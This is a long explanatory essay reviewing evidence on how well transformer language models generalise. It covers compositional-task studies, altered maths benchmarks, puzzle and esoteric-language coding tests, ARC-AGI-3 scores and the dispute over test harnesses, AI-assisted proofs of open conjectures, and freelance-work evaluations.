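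Compounding errors also can't fully explain GPT-4's results. Long multiplication takes 9 one-digit products for two three-digit numbers and 25 for two five-digit numbers, and the carries and additions grow at roughly the same rate. If independent errors had produced the 59% accuracy on three-digit numbers, accuracy on five-digit numbers should have been about 0.59^(25/9), or 23%. It was near zero, so GPT-4 probably made more errors per step on larger problems, as one would expect of a model that had not learned the procedure. But GPT-3 and GPT-4 came before the training methods that teach models to reason at length and revise their work, so their accuracy figures are now mostly of historical interest.

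### How many examples does a new combination take?

Even if a model eventually learns to combine operations, it may need a great many examples. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, trained 150-million-parameter networks from scratch, using the Llama design. In one task, the model follows a chain through a list of words. The last two characters of each word match the first two of the next word in the chain, which may be anywhere in the list. The answer is the series of words immediately to the right of the words in the chain.

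The network also learned simpler tasks, such as copying a list and following a chain, that together contained every operation the combined task needed. Learning the combined task still took about a million examples, roughly ten times as many as all the simpler tasks put together. A network not trained on the simpler tasks needed about as many, so training on the parts hardly helped. On three other tasks, including multiplication, the combination also took more examples than all of its parts put together.

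Thomm and colleagues also wrote a search program with 121 adjustable settings and gave it the simpler tasks as ready-made operations. It found the right combination from a single example. The comparison favours the program, which did not have to discover that the operations were separate, but it needed far less data than the transformers.

Much of the network's trouble seems to have come from hidden intermediate results. It learned the simpler tasks, including a version of the chain problem in which it also wrote down the words in the chain. In another test, Thomm and colleagues trained the middle layers of a smaller network to predict the hidden words. That network learned the full task from 300,000 examples, while the larger one still scored 0% after the same number.

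### Filling a gap in a rule

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) gives evidence for a more optimistic view. Gray used cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update together. In the main test, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours hold an odd number of 1s between them. This rule, three-bit parity, has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray withheld one entry by ignoring the model's predictions during training for cells where that pattern occurred.

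Flipping any bit changes parity, so the patterns most similar to the missing entry have the opposite answer. For example, if the missing entry is 011, which gives 0, the patterns that differ from it in one place (111, 001 and 010) all give 1. Gray proves that nearest-neighbour voting and several other methods based on similarity therefore get the missing entry wrong.

A two-layer transformer recovered the missing entry in 47 of 60 runs, using indirect evidence in the training data. The model predicted several updates in a row, taking its own predictions as the next input, so a wrong guess at a hidden cell caused errors in visible cells one update later. Gray found with an equation solver that the hidden outputs can't be worked out at all from one update, but two updates determine them completely.

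Learning from this evidence depended on long training and on the training method. With less than a quarter of the training, only 8 of 80 runs succeeded. Gray also tested a rule that depends on five cells. The model's accuracy on the hidden entries was 96.7% when the training signal flowed back through the whole series of updates, but 63.1% when it trained on single updates, about what it would get by always guessing the more common output.

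In a second experiment, the model had to work out which two of seven operations, such as AND or a bit shift, connected a few numbers. It also had to write out the intermediate result. Gray withheld one of the 49 ordered pairs of operations at a time. The model averaged 41.8% accuracy on the withheld pairs, compared with 4.3% for the best of the simpler methods. On the four pairs that Gray examined closely, accuracy fell sharply when the model no longer had to write the intermediate steps.

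These results refute the strong claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples. They don't show that transformers usually do more than interpolate, and 41.8% is far from mastery of a rule. It is also unclear how often language models get this kind of indirect evidence. In ordinary pretraining, the model always predicts the next token from the real text so far, so its earlier mistakes don't affect the text it sees next.

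### Which new combinations work?

Earlier studies disagreed about whether transformers can combine known functions, partly because a combination can look new when it is not. For example, sorting the letters of "banana" and then finding the most frequent one gives "a", and so does finding the most frequent letter and then sorting the result. A model trained on one order can therefore answer correctly for the other without combining anything.

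In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) use "composition equivalence" to mean that two series of functions always give the same output for the same input. They trained small transformers on series of two to six functions and tested them on series absent from training. "Direct" models produced only the final output, while "step-by-step" models also wrote the output of each function.

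One set of functions consisted of random one-to-one letter substitutions, which almost never produce equivalent series. Direct models scored 0% on new series of these functions, even series of only two, while step-by-step models were almost perfect. The other set consisted of ordinary text operations, such as sorting and extracting vowels, which produce many equivalent series. Direct models often did well on these, but mainly where the test shared equivalent series with the training data. Their accuracy was 70% when every test series had an equivalent in training, and 4% when Pruthi and colleagues removed even weak equivalences.

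Accuracy also depended on module coverage, meaning whether training had shown each function in the positions and next to the functions that the test required. To measure a mismatch in positions, Pruthi and colleagues compared how often each function f appears at a given position in the test and in training:

D = Σ over f of P_test(f) × log(P_test(f) / P_train(f)).

They averaged this quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, over all positions. It is zero when the frequencies match. If two functions each come first in half of the test series, but one of them came first in only 10% of the training series, the divergence at that position is about 0.51. If that function came first in only 1%, it is about 1.61. Accuracy fell steadily as the average divergence rose, for both step-by-step and direct models. Step-by-step models also did worse on series with more or fewer functions than in training,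 which Pruthi and colleagues attribute mainly to the change in coverage.

These two factors help explain why the other experiments had such different results. Thomm and colleagues' network had learned every operation but had to combine them without writing down the intermediate words, much like a direct model. Dziri and colleagues' GPT-3 wrote out its steps but still failed on larger problems, where familiar operations appear in positions that training had not covered. That is partly a failure of length generalisation. Transformers do best when each part appears in many settings during training and when either the model's output or the training signal includes the intermediate results. Varied data and written steps can meet both conditions without a new architecture, though even then Gray's networks recovered many of the withheld pairs only partly.

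Equivalence also affects larger models. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with several programs for the same function. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs for the functions in the test, and barely rose for functions absent from that data. Replacing the function names with random strings made little difference, so the model was not just recognising names. However, the programs differed in ways the team could not control, so equivalence may not be the only reason for the improvement.

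### School maths with new numbers and extra remarks

Researchers often test large models by altering a known test and seeing whether scores fall. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *GSM-Symbolic*, which first appeared in 2024. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths word problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Someone who understands a problem should do about equally well on every version.

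Many models did worse on the new versions:

| Model | Original 100 questions | Average on new versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | −7.9 |
| Phi-3 medium | 89.0% | 82.5% | −6.5 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | −6.0 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | −5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | +0.6 |

Changing the numbers lowered performance more than changing the names, and making the problems longer lowered it even more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

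The table gives limited support for such a general conclusion, because the strongest model in it, GPT-4o, hardly changed. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that nearly all the open models in the study were small, with 9 billion parameters or fewer. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others, and found that the change of version had a statistically significant effect on only 8 of them. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the other 12 are unaffected, but the drop is less general than it first seemed.

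The same re-evaluation found that the new versions tend to contain larger numbers, which partly or fully explains the drop for several models. Mirzadeh and colleagues meant to keep the numbers similar, but in their printed example, about a child's toys, the original answer is 14 and the template's answers range from 85 to 200. Some models may simply have been worse at arithmetic with larger numbers. The re-evaluation found no single cause for the effects that remained after other checks, and only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

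Mirzadeh and colleagues' most striking result was that accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points when they added a remark that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. Even GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%.

Apple did not release these questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses a reconstruction. Claude Opus 4.6 added a distracting remark to each of 945 questions, GPT-5.5 judged whether the remark was truly irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed. One question that failed included a remark that officials had later counted three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which might well change his total. The test covered GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the unfiltered questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the filtered ones, it fell by between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable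 from zero.

GPT-4o is the same version that the original study tested, so its recovery can't be due to progress in AI. The recovery suggests that many of the original remarks were ambiguous and that the model was trying to use information that seemed relevant. The filter may have been too strict, though, since it also removed a remark that some bags had held a different weight last season, which most readers would ignore. With only 117 questions, a real drop of a few points could also go unnoticed. When a second judge, Opus, kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Newer models therefore seem to handle altered school problems well, but this is only weak evidence about harder mathematics.

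### Long puzzles and written reasoning

Several of the same Apple researchers then tested models that reason at length before answering. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

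The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. On the Tower of Hanoi, giving them the solution procedure did not prevent the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had not learned general problem-solving methods.

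Alex Lawsen, an AI researcher, replied that parts of the test were unfair. In the river-crossing puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this is impossible, yet the study marked every model wrong. Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of space to write their answers. When he asked for a program to print the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote one.

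The point about unsolvable puzzles is clearly right. The limit on output explains only some of the other failures. At roughly ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 15 discs takes over 300,000 tokens, well above the study's 64,000-token limit for Claude and DeepSeek. But accuracy had already collapsed by about ten discs, a puzzle that takes 1,023 moves, or some 10,000 tokens. Compounding errors explain that collapse better. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right and never corrects a mistake would solve the ten-disc puzzle only 36% of the time.

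In late 2025 a team at Cognizant, an IT company, showed that errors need not compound in this way. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. It gave each move to a separate call of a small OpenAI model and repeated the call until one answer led by enough votes. The researchers had supplied the strategy, so the result shows that a system can carry out a long procedure reliably, but not that the model could have found the procedure. Lawsen's test has a similar weakness, since programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks.

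A model's written reasoning might also depend on its training data as much as its answers do. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues tested this with very small transformers trained from scratch. The models learned to apply two operations to short strings, moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet and rotating the order of the letters, and to write out each step. They were perfect on combinations of the operations they had seen in training. On a combination missing from training, their accuracy was close to zero, although their reasoning often looked fluent. They also failed on strings of other lengths. A little fine-tuning on the new cases fixed the failures, but Zhao and colleagues thought this widened the training distribution rather than producing real generalisation.

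These networks are thousands of times smaller than a modern language model and had only two operations to learn. If training leaves out one of the four possible pairs, a network can memorise the other three without treating the operations as separate parts. Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models were also small, but they learned six functions in many more combinations and handled new combinations almost perfectly. The narrow training data therefore probably caused much of the failure, so the result is weak evidence that written reasoning in general is a mirage. The test requires researchers to control everything the model has learned, so no current model has a comparable score.

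### Rare programming languages

Changing the programming language changes the form of a task but keeps the underlying problem the same. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or checking brackets, to be solved in five languages that people invented largely as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a tape of memory cells and change their values. Befunge-98 programs can run up, down, left or right across a grid. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. GitHub, the main public site for code, has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many projects tagged with Python as with each of these languages.

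Sharma and Chopra gave five models the documentation for each language and asked for a program, which passed only if it gave exactly the right output in six tests. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, no combination of model and prompting method solved more than 11.2%, and every solved problem was in the easiest quarter. Giving the models three worked examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the programs usually ran but often did the wrong thing, while in the other three languages most programs were invalid.

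The first version of the study, in March 2026, had an even lower headline figure. The *EsoLang-Bench* website gives the best model's overall score as 3.8% and presents the results as evidence that current coding ability relies on memorised training data.

A serious objection is that these languages are hard for anyone, whatever they have read. A good Python programmer would also struggle to write a sorting program in Brainfuck without running it. Sharma and Chopra reply that AI systems have won medals at mathematical olympiads and that models do well in less common practical languages such as Rust, so difficulty alone should not reduce scores to almost nothing. This only partly answers the objection, because neither example involves a language designed to be awkward. Sharma and Chopra accept that a proper test would need an invented language of matching complexity and models that had seen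 different amounts of it in training.

A follow-up with better tools changed the picture. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, put models in ordinary coding harnesses, where they could edit files and run programs as often as they liked. They worked through the same 80 problems in order and had three chances to submit each answer. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, took part in both studies:

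| Language | GitHub projects | Documentation only | Up to five attempts with feedback | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

So a fixed limit of the model did not cause most of the original failure. Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent, averaged 86.9% across the four languages. The leading score is 99.7%, so the test can no longer measure progress among the strongest systems.

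The successful agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the strange languages Brainfuck and Befunge-98, instead of writing it directly. To add two integers, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a generator that produced 24,500 bytes of working code. Python let it name memory cells and reuse tested pieces, while in raw Brainfuck a small edit can break all the code that follows.

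Sharma and colleagues then banned generators. Of 80 Brainfuck problems, Opus solved 27, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. When generators were allowed, GPT-5.4 did about as well writing them in JavaScript or Rust as in Python, while Opus did slightly worse with JavaScript and somewhat worse with Rust. By writing generators in familiar languages, the agents had turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. Whether this counts as generalisation depends on whether we are judging the network's own skill in the new language or what the whole system can do. The network's own skill is still weak, although GPT-5.4's 29 solved problems are far more than the 2 it solved without tools.

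Weaker agents gained much less from the same tools. Six agents scored within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairing Python software, but their average scores in the rare languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Advising the weaker agents to write a generator barely helped them. When Sharma and colleagues supplied pieces of generator code, but no solutions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53. The smallest Claude model, Haiku 4.5, went only from 4 to 7.

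The strongest agents may have seen some code in these languages during training, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the tasks lie strictly outside the training distribution. All the agents could also run their programs and see the results immediately. Many unfamiliar tasks don't allow this, and on those an agent's results may be closer to those the models got from documentation alone.

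## How do the strongest models do on problems made to be new?

The strongest models have been trained on so much public text and code that outsiders can rarely show that a task is new to them. One solution is to invent tasks and keep them secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, did this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games launched in March 2026. The best model scored 0.5% at launch, and by November one had reached 100%. Models have also proved famous open conjectures this year, but they still fall short on most paid freelance projects.

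### Games without instructions

The Foundation's earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Models now do very well on both. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of the same name, made up of games whose rules the player has to discover by acting. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

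The designers tried to make outside knowledge useless. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the notion that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers judged two games too similar if they could find one program that solved both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also made a million random moves in each game to check that nobody could win any level after the first by luck.

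Anyone can play 25 of the games. The other 110 are hidden. Of these, 55 are "semi-private" and used to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The other 55 are fully private and used for the Foundation's annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and have mostly different mechanics, so they are out-of-distribution relative to the public games by design, though not necessarily relative to everything a model trained on.

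Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time at a test centre in San Francisco, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. So its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people can finish each game, but a typical person would not finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of the public games that the average tester scored 48%.

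The score depends on the number of moves. For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. A model that completes the level in a moves, where a is no smaller than h, scores

(h/a)².

If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for the level and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can't make up for unfinished levels. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A model that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many moves as people scores only 25%, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model failed to finish.

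Only moves in the game count towards the score. A model may reason for any length of time between moves, so the score measures how much experience of a game the model needs, but not how much computing it uses.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The table shows how scores on the semi-private games rose. The standard harness (the software around the model) is the same for every company's models, while the provider harness uses memory features that the model's developer supplies.

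| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Foundation published the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from a news report on those results, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and are less certain than the rest. The Foundation's own results table gives one figure per model without naming the harness, so GPT-5.6's 7.78%, from the standard harness, appears in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%, from the provider harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*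 points out that many news stories, including one of TNW's own, compared these two scores. On the standard harness alone, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between the two models, which is still a very large rise for two months.

Even the standard harness has changed a little. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports a score of 1.5%, links to a new default prompt that explicitly invites the model to pass notes to its next turn. The launch prompt said only that the whole reply would carry over. This change could explain part of the rise in scores after March, but it can't explain the differences between models that the Foundation tested later.

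Only a small group of models gets high scores. In the same results table, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 5.81%, Claude Haiku 5.5 has 2.82% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small has 2.55%. Inkling 2 Small also scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, so a model can be good at finding rules in static grids yet do very badly when it has to discover them by acting. Cheaper models can score higher, though. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for a system that ran offline on a single graphics card.

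### How the spring models failed

The low scores from the spring are informative because the Foundation recorded every move. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, covering two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person then checked the findings.

The most common failure was identifying what a move did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In one game, the player recreates a pattern by turning a bucket to face the right way and then dipping it in paint. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket and the key that dipped it. It never combined them into a plan, and it scored 0% on the game.

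The models also misidentified the games as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, and then wasted moves testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The resemblance was only visual, so this is a clear case of training data hurting performance.

Sometimes a model won a level with a wrong idea of the game's rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves on the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept to that theory, clicked on each target to "fill" it, and got no further.

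Opus tended to settle on one theory quickly and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 produced more theories and was more likely to mention the right one, but it often failed to commit to one. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris or Pong.

These results may not all reflect limits of the networks. The replays come from the public games, and GPT-5.5 played in a special mode because the normal one did not return its reasoning. OpenAI later found that the standard harness deleted its models' private reasoning after every move, which could easily make a model look as though it had learned nothing from the previous level. The deletion explains the mistaken analogies less well, because a model that remembered calling a game Breakout might have kept the idea even longer.

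### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that did turn observations into rules. Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand of its own, recording where objects were, which control moved which part and what to do next. One plan was three instructions to lengthen or shorten coloured mechanisms in a given order. Claude Opus 5 had shown something similar in July. According to the technology site The Decoder, it translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, and the ARC Prize Foundation credited its lead at the time to stronger logical reasoning.

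With the provider harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The Foundation found an almost binary pattern, in which a strong model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it has understood the game. The Foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

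The comparison is slightly unfair to the human testers. They had 90 minutes for a series of games and received $5 for each one they completed, so they had reason to play fast and little reason to save moves. When a move takes a second, pressing a key to see what happens may be sensible. Astra could think at length before each move. Its most accurate run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the testers' fee came to about $13 per game attempted.

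Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't learn an unfamiliar rule from a little experience. Astra's weights did not change as it played, so everything it learned about a game was in the text it had seen and written since the game began.

### Does the harness reveal ability or supply it?

OpenAI started the dispute over harnesses in July. It could not understand how GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an open mathematical problem and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed but scored 7.8% on simple puzzle games. Its engineers found two features of the standard harness that limited the model's memory. After each move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the visible reply. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

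OpenAI then ran the public games with the settings it uses in its own products. These settings keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the conversation when it gets too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. According to The Decoder, the Foundation replied that its official scores use a standardised method without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair.

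Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that a harness built for these games measures its designers' ingenuity more than the model's intelligence. But it predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up inside commercial models, as chain of thought did.

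OpenAI's memory settings are general in that sense, and in September the Foundation began to report scores for both kinds of harness. Astra's results at each level of reasoning effort were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

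TNW points to the top row. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher in the provider harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. On this view, the harness accounts for more of the score than the reasoning does.

With the standard harness, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning, and almost as well as with medium. A plausible explanation is that a model without private reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, which the standard harness passes on. At low effort, it does some of that work in private and then loses it. If so, Astra's scores depended on whether it could keep its conclusions, which the provider harness let it do at every setting. The Foundation has not tested this explanation.

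There are good arguments that the provider harness reveals an ability the model already has. It contains no hints about the games. It lets the model keep its earlier thoughts from move to move, as people do when they play. Memory alone was also not enough for a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached only 38.3% with these features on the easier public games.

But deciding what to remember is part of the task too. The standard harness lets a model write notes for itself, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, but Astra lost more than a third of the available score when it had to rely on them. The Foundation thinks that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Foundation also can't inspect the reasoning that the provider harness preserves, so outsiders can't check what it contains.

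The provider score is probably the better evidence on whether transformers generalise poorly. Transformers reason over many steps by reading back what they have written, so a test that removes most of this text measures something other than whether the model can learn a new rule. The standard score is better evidence of how well a model organises its own memory, and it is the only fair way to compare companies.

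Some harnesses supply much more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 98.98% on the public games in July, when the best verified score on the hidden ones was still far lower. If a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the total. More importantly, people chose Schema's method of investigation, whereas Astra came up with a similar method itself when the Foundation gave it a place to run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions.

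### How new were the games to the models?

A model might do well on hidden games because it has practised on thousands of similar ones. The Foundation itself has made the most detailed case for this worry. Its January 2026 report, *ARC Prize 2025*, found that the reasoning of the best models depended on how well their training covered the subject. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that models can automate work where the underlying model knows enough about the field and there is an exact way to check answers. It adds that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge of the field in this way.

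The paper also describes how a company could train for a puzzle test without seeing its hidden puzzles. A model invents and solves new puzzles of the same type, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, the invented puzzles are so numerous and varied that most hidden ones are close to something in the training data. The Foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC. But in its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles.

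That observation shows that Gemini had seen ARC material. It doesn't show how much of its score came from practice, since a model can recognise a puzzle's format and still have to solve it. Inkling 2 Small's results fit the suspicion a little better, because heavy practice on grid puzzles would explain its high scores on the grids and very low score on the games. They also fit the simpler explanation that exploring a game over hundreds of moves is harder than solving a puzzle that is fully visible from the start.

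Developers could train models for ARC-AGI-3 in the same way. The Foundation published 25 games and the software that runs them, and each game gives an exact signal when the player has won. The launch paper lists training on lookalike games as a form of overfitting that the official leaderboard should discount "to the extent possible". The Foundation's analysis of Astra doesn't establish whether OpenAI trained on such games. The speed of the rise in scores doesn't establish it either, because more general training on games, code and long tasks could have had the same effect.

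If Astra had practised on similar games, its result would be weaker but would still show some generalisation, because the hidden games have mechanics that the public ones lack and Astra had to work them out from the screen. It would have generalised from many invented games to others of the same broad type, whereas without that practice it would have generalised to games much less like anything in its training. Current evidence doesn't show which happened, and the same is true for the programming agents that learned Brainfuck.

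The games are also new in only a narrow way. They have a fixed goal and a few controls, and nothing changes while the player thinks. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful observation can settle a question. ARC Prize acknowledges these limits and says that Astra's results are progress towards generalisation but not proof of general intelligence. Its next test, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027, will measure whether models can invent new ideas.

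### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics already provides a test of that sort. If nobody has proved a conjecture, the training data can't contain a proof of it. This is a much stronger guarantee that an answer is new than a hidden game provides.

Models have passed this test several times in 2026. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that any network where no single link holds two parts together has a collection of loops that covers every link exactly twice. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, along with a computer-checked version, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles, in all dimensions, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle in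 every direction. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread, followed in November. Faisal credits it to the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude.

These proofs show that models can do more than repeat or lightly edit what they have read. Many new proofs, by people as well as by models, probably combine known techniques in new ways, and doing that is compositional generalisation. The small networks that failed to combine two letter substitutions are therefore a poor guide to what the largest systems can do.

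The proofs say less about unfamiliar fields. Mathematics has a vast literature, and developers can train models on it with exact grading, so it meets both of the Foundation's conditions. Checkable answers also help when the model is at work. Suppose a model had only a 0.1% chance of finding a proof in one attempt. The chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^N,

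which is 99.3% for 5,000 attempts. A proof checker can pick out the one that works, so a model that nearly always fails could still solve the problem. Real attempts are not independent, and these figures are invented for illustration, but a list of solved problems can't show how often the models fail. The Riemann proof also had a mathematician involved, and it is unclear how much he contributed to its direction.

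GPT-5.6 Sol is an especially clear example of ability that is uneven in a way that would be surprising in a person. It had solved a famous problem in graph theory, yet in the same month it did worse than the average member of the public on simple games, even with OpenAI's preferred settings.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., *Remote Labor Index*, 2025) tests models on work whose quality no program can check. Agents attempt real projects that freelancers were paid to complete, and the score is the share of projects in which people judge the agent's result to be at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 about 21% each.

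That is fast progress. If there were no ties, people would prefer the work of a second, equally skilled freelancer only about half the time, so 41.3% is a better score than it may seem. Astra's 21% is well below half, even though Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on almost every level of the games.

The freelance work is not especially novel either. Each project is new, but people do these kinds of work for money every day, and the internet is full of examples. Yet models do much worse on these projects than on games that designers invented to resemble nothing else. We would expect the opposite if distance from the training distribution were the main thing that made tasks hard.

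Feedback probably explains part of the difference. A game shows the result of every move, and a proof checker rejects a faulty step. A freelancer's client may want something the brief only implies, and the agent finds out whether it succeeded only after handing in the work. This also makes such work harder to train on with reinforcement learning. Freelance projects also differ from games in length, in the files and software they involve, and in how many things must all be right, so the index can't isolate the effect of feedback.

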